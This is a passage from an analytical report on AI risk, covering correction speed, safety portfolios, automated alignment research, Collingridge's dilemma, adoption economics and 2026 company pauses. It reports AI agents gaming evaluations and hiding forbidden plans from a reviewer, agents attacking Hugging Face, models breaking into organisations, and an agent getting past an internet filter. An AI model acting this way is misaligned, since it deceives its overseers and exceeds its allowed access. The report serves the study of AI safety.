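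The number of chances developers get to correct a problem depends on how fast AI progresses compared with how fast they can find and check a fix. If the first clear warning comes twelve months before the critical system, and each fix takes four months to find and check, developers can complete three rounds of correction. If AI progress is twice as fast but each fix still takes four months, they have six months and can complete only one round.

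The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reply in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people and organisations take time to adopt new products even after a method has been invented and products have been built with it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that people can correct its faults along the way, as they did with earlier technologies.

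Slow adoption protects people from an AI whose power comes from the access they give it, but much less from one that takes access for itself. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the attack stopped well short of catastrophe and that people were able to investigate and respond to it, which is how ordinary correction works.

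### Evidence that would separate these views

Christiano's reply implies that serious faults should first appear in milder forms in weaker models, and that most fixes should keep working in the next model. Developers can check the second prediction by recording a forecast for each fix before they train the next model. Suppose his view gives each fix a 90 percent chance of carrying over, and a more pessimistic view gives it 60 percent. Five successes would then favour his view by (0.9/0.6)^5, or about 7.6 to 1, while a single failure would favour the pessimistic view by 4 to 1.

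Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a long run of successes, however, because their argument is about the step to a system that can seize control. Repeated failures would strengthen their argument much more than repeated successes would weaken it. The closest evidence about that step would come from tests in which a model seems to have a real opportunity to seize control, but a pass is hard to interpret if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

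If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will gain authority slowly and serious incidents will mostly come from products in everyday use. Their view would lose support if companies routinely gave new models wide access within weeks, or if the worst incidents kept coming from inside AI companies. It would gain support if models became far more capable while incidents stayed small and the same ordinary security measures kept containing them.

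The three views recommend different actions. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build such systems with anything like present methods. Christiano's earlier reply favours finding and studying failures in weaker models, while Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society resilient to accidents and misuse. If developers have to replace their fixes with every new model, that may be a sign of relying too much on gradual correction. Relying on it too little may mean that years pass without the predicted failures while people go without useful treatments and products.

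### Three approaches with even odds

Suppose three safety approaches each have a 50 percent chance of working, and developers can use all three without one interfering with another. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent.

Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that all three rest on the same mistake, such as a belief that models write down their real reasoning. For each approach to keep its 50 percent chance overall, it must have a chance of 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent, when there is no shared mistake. The chance that at least one works is then

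0.7 × (1 − 0.29³) ≈ 0.68.

A fourth approach that depends on the same assumption would raise the chance of success only to about 69.5 percent, and adding more could never raise it above 70. Replacing one of the three with an independent approach that has only a 20 percent chance of working would raise it to 71 percent. A long shot can therefore add more than another promising method that depends on the same assumption. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, works on one such long shot, a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely.

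If developers can use only one approach and can't tell which works, having three to choose from doesn't help. Their chance stays at 50 percent, and including the long shot would lower it. Diversity then pays only if they can tell the approaches apart. Suppose a test passes 90 percent of approaches that work and 30 percent of those that don't, and developers pick at random among those that pass, or among all three if none does. The chances are:

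| How developers choose | Independent approaches | 30 percent chance of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One approach, picked blindly | 50% | 50% |
| One approach, picked with the imperfect test | 71% | 61% |
| One approach, picked with a perfect test | 87.5% | 68% |

Using all three together gives the same chances as the perfect test. Even the imperfect test adds 21 percentage points when the approaches are independent, so research into telling good approaches from bad ones can be worth as much as research into new approaches.

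Spreading effort across several approaches also leaves less for each. If splitting a budget three ways cut each approach's chance of working from 50 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one worked would be 49 percent even if their outcomes were fully independent, slightly worse than the 50 percent from funding only one. Spreading effort helps most when each approach can make real progress on a small budget.

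The probability that the approaches share a mistake is the hardest of these figures to estimate, because people who knew about the mistake would correct it. Funders can at least list the assumptions each approach needs and pay someone to challenge those that several approaches share. If several supposedly different methods fail on the same new model, the portfolio was less diverse than it looked.

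### What automated researchers can fix

AI agents can now try far more methods than human researchers can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of AI models, one at a time. The faults included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents surveyed the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents shared their results and had up to 48 hours to work.

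Each method was scored on three to five tests of the fault, and it scored zero unless it improved the model's results on all of them. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the small model to copy a stronger one. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They checked the best methods on a test the agents did not know about, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

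The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The selected methods also reduced nearly all the faults in the simulated conversations, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The improvements were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The result did not generalise when agents optimised a single test instead of several.

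Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults for which people submitted one, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so agents could make it much cheaper to search for methods where good tests exist.

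One experiment came closer to the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which the system to be made safe is stronger than the ones people have worked with. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 had been optimising results on the same kind of audit, so the trained model's score may overstate the improvement. The experiment is also weak evidence about what would happen if the gap in capability were large.

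A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from the detected attempts, but they warn that an agent more intent on high scores could manipulate the evaluation itself.

### Failures that nobody has a test for

The hidden test gives some reason to expect improvement in situations that resemble the measured ones, but almost no reason to expect improvement on faults that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no test, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to study.

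Suppose the danger from a model amounts to ten units, six from faults that developers have tests for and four from faults they don't. Removing 90 percent of the measured danger leaves 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 units, so the total falls by just over half. Faults without tests now make up 87 percent of the remaining danger, up from 40 percent. As developers fix more of the faults they can test for, their tests measure a smaller share of the danger that remains.

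Researchers could find out how far such success spreads by training a model against nine of the faults and measuring the tenth. If the tenth usually improved, they would have some reason to hope that unknown faults improve too. If it stayed the same or got worse, good scores would mean much less. It could get worse because, as Chen and colleagues note, training a model to behave consistently can strengthen bad tendencies it already has. For this reason, they had Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together.

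Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the hardest alignment work cannot be scored reliably. Someone must judge how much a test of honesty reveals about a system that could do serious harm, and then combine many such findings into one estimate of risk. People often misjudge these tasks in systematic ways. AI agents trained to win human approval would therefore make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice, even if the agents had no wish to deceive anyone. They may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

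Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about evidence that looks independent but isn't. Such evidence can make a conclusion wildly overconfident even if every paper behind it is competent. They imagine ten papers that all indicate a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, and all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous starts at 50 percent. A paper on a safe model is always favourable, while a paper on a dangerous one is favourable half the time. If the papers are independent, ten favourable ones reduce the chance of danger to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and the papers would then be favourable either way, the chance of danger is still about 9 percent.

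Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that an invisible medium carried light. Experiments eventually corrected them, and they could be wrong for decades without endangering anyone. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose practising on finished research projects too recent for the agents to know about, so that people can compare the agents' judgments with the real results. They also suggest exercises in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them. If the second team misses most of the errors, people should not yet rely on a favourable safety assessment to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

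### Which problems can wait for later AI

Many plans for advanced AI rely on each generation of systems to help make the next one safe. Even if each handover from one generation to the next had an independent 95 percent chance of being sound, ten in a row would have only about a 60 percent chance of all being sound. Later systems can make the remaining steps easier, but only if people were right to trust them.

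MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a bolder version of this plan, in which people need to solve only alignment now. On this view, if they fail, AI takes over and their other plans don't matter, and if they succeed, superintelligent AI can deal with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people should start work on a problem now if it will arise before superintelligent AI can help, if the opportunity to solve it will close early, or if the work would change when and how people use AI assistance.

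New biological weapons could meet the first condition, because an AI might help someone make a pathogen well before any AI could organise a worldwide defence. The exact tax rates for an economy run mostly by machines probably meet none of the three, since a government can correct bad rates later. Someone who defers a problem should therefore be able to say which system will solve it, who will control that system, and what harm could happen in the meantime. If the expected date for trustworthy help keeps moving later while the harm gets closer, they should stop waiting.

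Rival countries can lose the opportunity to make a workable agreement if they prepare too late. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model of two states racing to build AI that matches human abilities. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, until such AI arrives, it repeatedly chooses whether to keep an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is keeping the agreement. The threat of punishment also weakens as the race nears its end, because little time remains to carry it out. A superintelligent adviser could not restore that time, so states that might want an agreement later must first set up registers of large computers, inspections and ways of checking compliance.

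The question of what to leave to later AI now overlaps with a dispute over who should be in charge. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses "handoverism" for plans that let AI systems take control. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that people don't want this but have no workable alternative. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denies that AI developers silently agree on a handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using monitoring and trustworthy AI to stay ahead of dangerous AI. Mowshowitz replies that this needs a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

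Asking an AI for help is different from giving it authority, because people can compare its advice with other evidence and reject it. The difference shrinks if they can no longer judge the advice or don't have time to. If people in a company or government approve a growing share of important decisions without understanding them, that would be an early sign that the organization is handing control to AI without having chosen to.

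### Preparing for several strategies at once

Governments face a similar choice on a larger scale. A RAND report published in September 2026 recommends that the United States prepare for several possible strategies instead of committing itself to one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises this "Freedom of Action" strategy. It has four parts:

1. Invest in AI safety, protect people's ability to run their own affairs, and share the benefits of AI.
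2. Develop ways to see what the most advanced AI systems can do, at home and abroad, and to verify agreements about them.
3. Adapt military and other security institutions to AI.
4. Help citizens, companies and officials respond to disruption, including with emergency plans.

These investments are meant to keep seven broader strategies available. The United States could dominate AI development, develop AI jointly with countries including China, or prepare society while developers coordinate informally. It could seek a verified worldwide halt above certain thresholds, or stop its own most advanced work and prevent other countries from continuing theirs, by force if necessary. If everything else failed, it could build self-sustaining settlements to protect some survivors. The seventh strategy is to accelerate AI development and rely on competition to make it safe.

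The report ties the choice among them to five uncertainties:

| What nobody yet knows | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development becomes more attractive |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using it becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress development |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
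| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
| Can controls on technology stop AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead despite others' restraint |

Some of the proposed investments would be useful whatever the answers are. Better knowledge of AI systems abroad helps a government whether it wants a treaty or fears an attack. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the current American approach mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on its brakes.

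Other RAND work reaches similar conclusions. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also call for institutions that preserve human agency and for enough international stability to build them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This agreement deserves less weight than agreement between unrelated institutions would, because papers from the same institution are more likely to share assumptions.

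A weakness of Freedom of Action is that preparing for one strategy can make another harder. If the United States rebuilds its armed forces around AI, China may conclude that it is seeking dominance and refuse a joint programme or a halt. Officials can also overestimate their ability to carry out a plan. To test whether they could verify a halt, for example, they could run an exercise in which inspectors have a month to establish whether a large AI company is obeying a hypothetical one. If the inspectors can't do it, a verified halt is not yet an option, and the government should either fund the work needed to make it one or stop counting on it.

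### When partial safety makes failure worse

Some safety measures may increase the eventual harm by letting a dangerous technology grow further before it fails. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

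The argument about AI has the same form. A serious failure will happen at some point, and it will probably be worse the more powerful AI is by then. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when that failure comes. If people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

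Suppose that without a safety measure, AI causes an accident that kills 10,000 people, and everyone gives up the technology as a result. With the measure, the first accident, if there is one, comes years later and kills 10 million. The measure would have to prevent the accident altogether in 999 cases out of 1,000 to break even on expected deaths.

But this calculation assumes that companies will stop after the small accident. If they repair the damage and carry on, the larger accident may still happen, and withholding the safety measure will only have added 10,000 deaths. The argument is strongest where an early failure would lead people to stop or find a real solution, which can be judged partly by how they responded to the last serious incident.

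The premise that failure is certain is also a strong one. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfection gets increasingly hard to achieve, and that even when safety and danger are evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead. But failure is not certain if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Whether AI safety can improve that fast is an open empirical question, which the climber example does not settle.

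The premise that later failures are worse depends on the safety measure. It applies to measures that only let AI grow more powerful before a failure, as chalk helps a climber go higher before a fall. Limits on what an AI system can reach, or emergency plans for power and water supplies, work more like a net because they reduce the harm when a failure happens. A rule that slows the growth of AI's abilities can postpone the first failure without making AI more powerful when it happens. The premise also weakens once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, since further delay then gives people more years of life and more time to find a solution. Cappelen and colleagues reply that some outcomes, such as endless torture, could be worse than extinction.

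Despite these weak points in the argument, fixes that remove only visible faults are a real danger. If training stops a model from telling small lies but leaves it willing to deceive people when the stakes are high, users will trust it with more, and developers will lose the early warnings that Christiano's reply depends on. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping a copy of each model from before the fix in a secure system and studying how the copy behaves as its opportunities grow. They can also refuse to give the corrected model more access until it passes tests unlike the ones used to correct it.

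## Keeping the ability to change course

Any safety method can fail, and the decision to build a technology may itself be a mistake. People who can't tell beforehand which of their decisions are wrong can still arrange to notice mistakes early and undo them. This usually has drawbacks, such as slower progress or the need for spare equipment, so they have to decide how much the ability to change course is worth.

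### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why correction comes too late is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by the British scholar David Collingridge. He argues, according to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology. At first they can change it easily, but they don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow".

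Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or social changes they would bring. Today the harm is obvious, but change is hard because whole cities depend on cars.

A technology becomes entrenched when so many other things depend on it that changing it means changing them too. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares such a technology to a train that has to follow its track. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes other obstacles to change that Collingridge identified. Competing firms or countries may all try to perfect the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts who work for an industry may dismiss criticism of it. Large installations that take years to build tie up so much money that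 their owners are reluctant to abandon them.

Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. If an electricity company expects demand to grow and builds large power stations just in case, its customers get used to plentiful power and use more of it. The forecast then appears right, and the company builds more large power stations.

### How leaded petrol lasted

In the early 1920s, General Motors developed a more powerful engine to compete with Ford, but it knocked badly because the petrol ignited too early. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that the company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that a lead compound solved the problem. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Vaclav Smil, mentions another solution, which was to build smaller, more efficient engines that ran on better fuel. Adding alcohol to petrol also worked as well as lead, and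 experts considered it cleaner, but it promised much less profit.

Scientists suspected the danger before leaded petrol was in wide use. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that General Motors had considered the question seriously. He said the company had no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Within about two years of production starting, the lead compound had killed around a dozen factory workers and made many others mentally ill. At a conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

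General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the compound on animals, and the company that made it had the right to approve the reports before publication. Other scientists objected that the study used too few animals for too short a time. For decades afterwards, hardly anyone outside the industry investigated. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times as much lead in their bodies as people did before the industrial revolution. Lead damages children's brains, and most of the damage is permanent. Needleman and Gee count 50 to 70 years between Henderson's warning and the removal of lead from petrol in the United States and then Europe.

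Catalytic converters helped to end the use of leaded petrol. They clean a car's exhaust, but lead ruins the platinum in them, so they needed unleaded petrol. Dependence between technologies usually protects an entrenched one, but here it had the opposite effect. According to a paper from the Oxford Lead Symposium, American regulators also ordered reductions in lead on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter that didn't need platinum. The industry fought these rules as far as the Supreme Court and lost.

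The case only partly fits Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge assumed that people know too little at first to justify control, but in 1925 experts had good reason to expect harm, and a cleaner alternative was available. They lacked proof, and the companies selling the compound controlled most of the research that could have provided it. The cost of independent research before general sale would have been very small compared with the harm from fifty years of lead poisoning.

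### Decisions that stay correctable

Collingridge concluded that people should stop relying on predictions about new technologies and favour decisions that are easy to correct. As Croy reports, a decision meets this standard if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little harm in the meantime.

Suppose an electricity company can build either one large power station over ten years or a hundred small ones, ten each year. If demand is disappointing after three years, the company can stop with thirty working small stations, whereas the large station would be three tenths built and produce nothing. Power from the small stations will probably be more expensive, so the company pays extra for being able to stop.

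Genus and Stirling list four signs Collingridge used to recognise inflexible technology: long construction times, large units, high capital costs, and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. When nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost, he advised choosing the option with lower fixed costs, so that less money is lost if it fails.

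By these standards, some decisions about AI are much easier to correct than others. As 80,000 Hours points out, people could go on using today's models if companies stopped training stronger ones, so a pause in training need not disrupt ordinary users. But the strongest models require data centres with enormous numbers of specialised chips, and investors who have paid for these will want them used. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it loses that option once it publishes the model's files.

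### Where the dilemma overstates the problem

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice depends on predictions that Collingridge himself considered impossible. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Developers can spend only part of their budget on finding and correcting errors, and they can't decide how much without some idea of how frequent and serious the errors will be. A less flexible approach may be better when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

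Croy also argues that keeping options open is valuable only if the desirable options remain, because every decision closes some options and opens others. Judging whether they will remain takes some prediction, and he thinks people can usually predict a new technology's effects to some degree. He thinks they should develop some correctable designs, but that not every design has to be correctable.

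Liebert and Schmidt criticise Collingridge for imagining a controller who stands outside the technology, when researchers and firms shape it from within. They also find him vague about what counts as early or late. They warn that his criteria, if applied strictly, could prevent people from developing any new technology.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience and finds it less disabling than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. If a new factory process releases mercury, for example, scientists already know what mercury does. Regulators tend to act late, such as when millions of dirty cars are already on the road, but they do catch up.

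Nuclear power and civil aviation are successes of another kind. Their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so the risks are hard to calculate. But there are few nuclear plants, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The only large-scale failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, released so little radiation that it is projected to cause no deaths.

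The article acknowledges that catching up works only if the damage is still reversible. It also identifies three kinds of risk that are harder to manage: those that cause harm in newly discovered ways, those that depend heavily on how people and governments react, and those from technologies with broad, poorly defined abilities. AI probably poses all three. However, only a few companies train the strongest models, which makes control easier than if thousands did.

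Knowing about a risk in time may not be enough to prevent harm. The article cites research on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate, and overfishing continues despite laws against it. To prevent this, the people who set the limits would have to be independent of those who profit from a larger catch, because more flexible boats would not be enough.

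### What an open choice is worth

Economists had begun to work out the value of keeping a choice open before Collingridge wrote his book. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both papers showed that people who judge an irreversible project only by its average result, ignoring what they could learn by waiting, will go ahead too often. A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still cut it down next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value. It exists even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

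In a simple example, people can use a technology for two periods. It yields 10 per period with probability 0.8 or loses 30 per period with probability 0.2, and the outcome is the same in both periods. One period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Not using the technology is worth 0, and the second period counts as much as the first.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
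|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, irreversibly | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and learn the truth in the meantime | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw the technology if it is harmful | 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |
| Wait, when people can learn only through use | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Try it at 10 percent of full scale, irreversibly | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 7.4 | 7.6 |

Waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful is worth 8, while adopting it irreversibly is worth 4, which is still better than nothing. Waiting is worth more because people avoid both periods of harm if the technology turns out to be harmful. The difference of 4 is the option value. If people can learn only by using the technology, waiting teaches them nothing and they lose a period of benefits.

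These sums partly answer Croy's question about how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes. If waiting would reveal the truth, making immediate adoption reversible is worth 2, because it raises the value from 8 to 10. If the only alternative is to adopt irreversibly, it is worth 6. But Croy is right that some prediction is necessary, because these sums require at least rough probabilities.

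The 10 percent trial does well because the example assumes that a trial of any size reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, people are stuck with only a tenth of it. Smaller trials do even better under this assumption, and a 1 percent trial would be worth 7.96, but real trials can be too small to reveal anything.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economic models of AI adoption differ on whether to go slowly largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn what the technology does. People can learn by waiting, which means finding out as time passes without using more of it, or by doing, which means using more of it to find out.

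Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society can learn about a new technology's dangers by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, and the more capable it is by then, the greater the damage. Some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. Schools, for instance, might be unable to abandon language models even after it was clear that they harmed learning.

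Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose the chance starts at 20 percent and that, if a disaster is coming, its hazard rate is 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after twenty to about 3 percent. The model assumes that people learn this at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology.

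A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain this year > μ · λ · η · (loss if trapped),

where λ is the hazard rate of a coming disaster and η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back. The loss includes the damage and lost output in all later years. If η is 0.5, the chance of a disaster that traps the sector is at first 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent a year. If the new technology raises a sector's output by a fifth, it is then worth adopting only where being trapped would cost less than 20 years of the sector's output. After ten quiet years, the limit rises to about 47 years of output, even if the technology has not improved. Sectors with less to lose should therefore adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should typically start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

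They also find that if the possible damage is large, people should eventually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Suppose people discount the future at 5 percent a year. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year is worth about 33 today if it grows by 2 percent a year and 100 if it grows by 4 percent, so faster growth triples the loss from being trapped. With faster growth, more of the benefits also lie far in the future, so postponing them by a year gives up only 1 percent of their total value, compared with about 3 percent in the slower case. In the early years, however, faster growth can justify quicker adoption, because the new technology soon outperforms the old one by a wider margin.

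Unregulated firms in this model adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it can't do that, it can still help by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people can discover AI's harms only by using it. His model has two periods, and the chance of noticing harm in the first equals the level of adoption. If AI is harmful and people adopt it at 10 percent of full scale, they have a 10 percent chance of finding out in the first period.

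When people can reverse adoption, Gans finds that they should use AI either fully or not at all, because they learn the most from full use. With the payoffs in the example, full use is worth 10 − 40μ in the first period and 10 − 10μ in the second, where μ is the chance of harm, so it is worthwhile when μ is below 40 percent. If people learned nothing from use, the limit would be 25 percent.

When adoption is irreversible, his assumption greatly reduces the value of a small trial. A 10 percent trial of a harmful technology misses the harm nine times out of ten, and people then adopt it everywhere. The value of the trial falls from 7.6 to

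0.2 + 8 − 0.06 − 5.4 = 2.74.

The first two terms are the average result of the trial and the second-period gain if the technology is safe. The 0.06 is the expected loss when people notice the harm but cannot undo the trial, and the 5.4 is the expected loss when they do not notice it. The best choice is to adopt at about two thirds of full scale, which is worth about 4.7, somewhat more than adopting fully at once. Some irreversible adoption can be worthwhile even when using the technology causes a loss on average. If the chance of harm is 28 percent, full use loses an average of 1.2 a period, but starting at 43 percent of full scale is still worth about 0.3 because of what people learn.

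Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before the technology is widespread. Gans calls this "lab learning". Each assumption fits some harms better than others. Researchers can learn from laboratory tests that an AI model finds flaws in software, but not what ten years of AI tutoring does to children. Anyone choosing between delay and a trial should therefore say which harm they want to learn about and how it would come to light.

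Some harms, such as the cancers caused by asbestos, take both use and time to appear. Exposing more workers to asbestos in the first year would not have revealed the cancers any sooner. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both use and the passage of time. Based on this model, they propose a limit on how fast a technology grows, which regulators would adjust as they learn.

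Neither kind of learning protects people if the first clear evidence of danger is an existential catastrophe. In Gans's model, people survive the first period and can act on what they learned. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, years without a disaster are reassuring only because, if one were coming, it could have struck in any of them. That is not true of a technology that is still too weak to be dangerous. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) warn that when harm comes from rare, extreme events, the absence of disasters can make a developer just optimistic enough to continue when society would prefer to stop. They recommend a hard limit on development that regulators move only when their own beliefs change. They treat research itself as irreversible because people can't unlearn how to build a bomb.

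### Stopping in 2026

A decision that is reversible in principle can still be hard to correct, because someone has to notice the mistake and be willing to stop. AI companies had to do both several times in 2026.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the most serious in its safety framework.

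OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). 80,000 Hours reports that the company used the time to strengthen security and run more safety tests. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September despite the testers' doubts.

About three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the Press Trust of India (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it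 would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The second pause suggests the first round of improvements had left important gaps.

OpenAI also abandoned a release before any customers depended on it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. By Collingridge's criteria, this was a good time to find a fault, since no one outside the company had to give anything up. But shelving a release protects people only from the dangers of public use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either.

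Anthropic's mistakes may have gone unnoticed for longer. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. Pausing only the riskier environments is much less disruptive than stopping all training, but it works only if the company can identify them.

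In each case, the company responsible for the mistake decided what to stop and when to start again. Stopping may also become harder. According to 80,000 Hours, a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind its competitors, but the same pause could put it several months behind if a competitor's AI could do all of that competitor's research. Collingridge described how competition can entrench a design in this way, but here it would also lock companies into a pace of development.

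The companies' rules already allow for this pressure. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

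A reasonable argument for such conditions is that if only the more careful companies stop, the less careful ones will build the strongest systems. But when two companies are level, a rule like Anthropic's would not require either to pause, because neither has a significant lead. That is also when both have the strongest incentive to cut corners. Companies do sometimes pause without being required to, as some did in 2026, but most of those pauses lasted only weeks.

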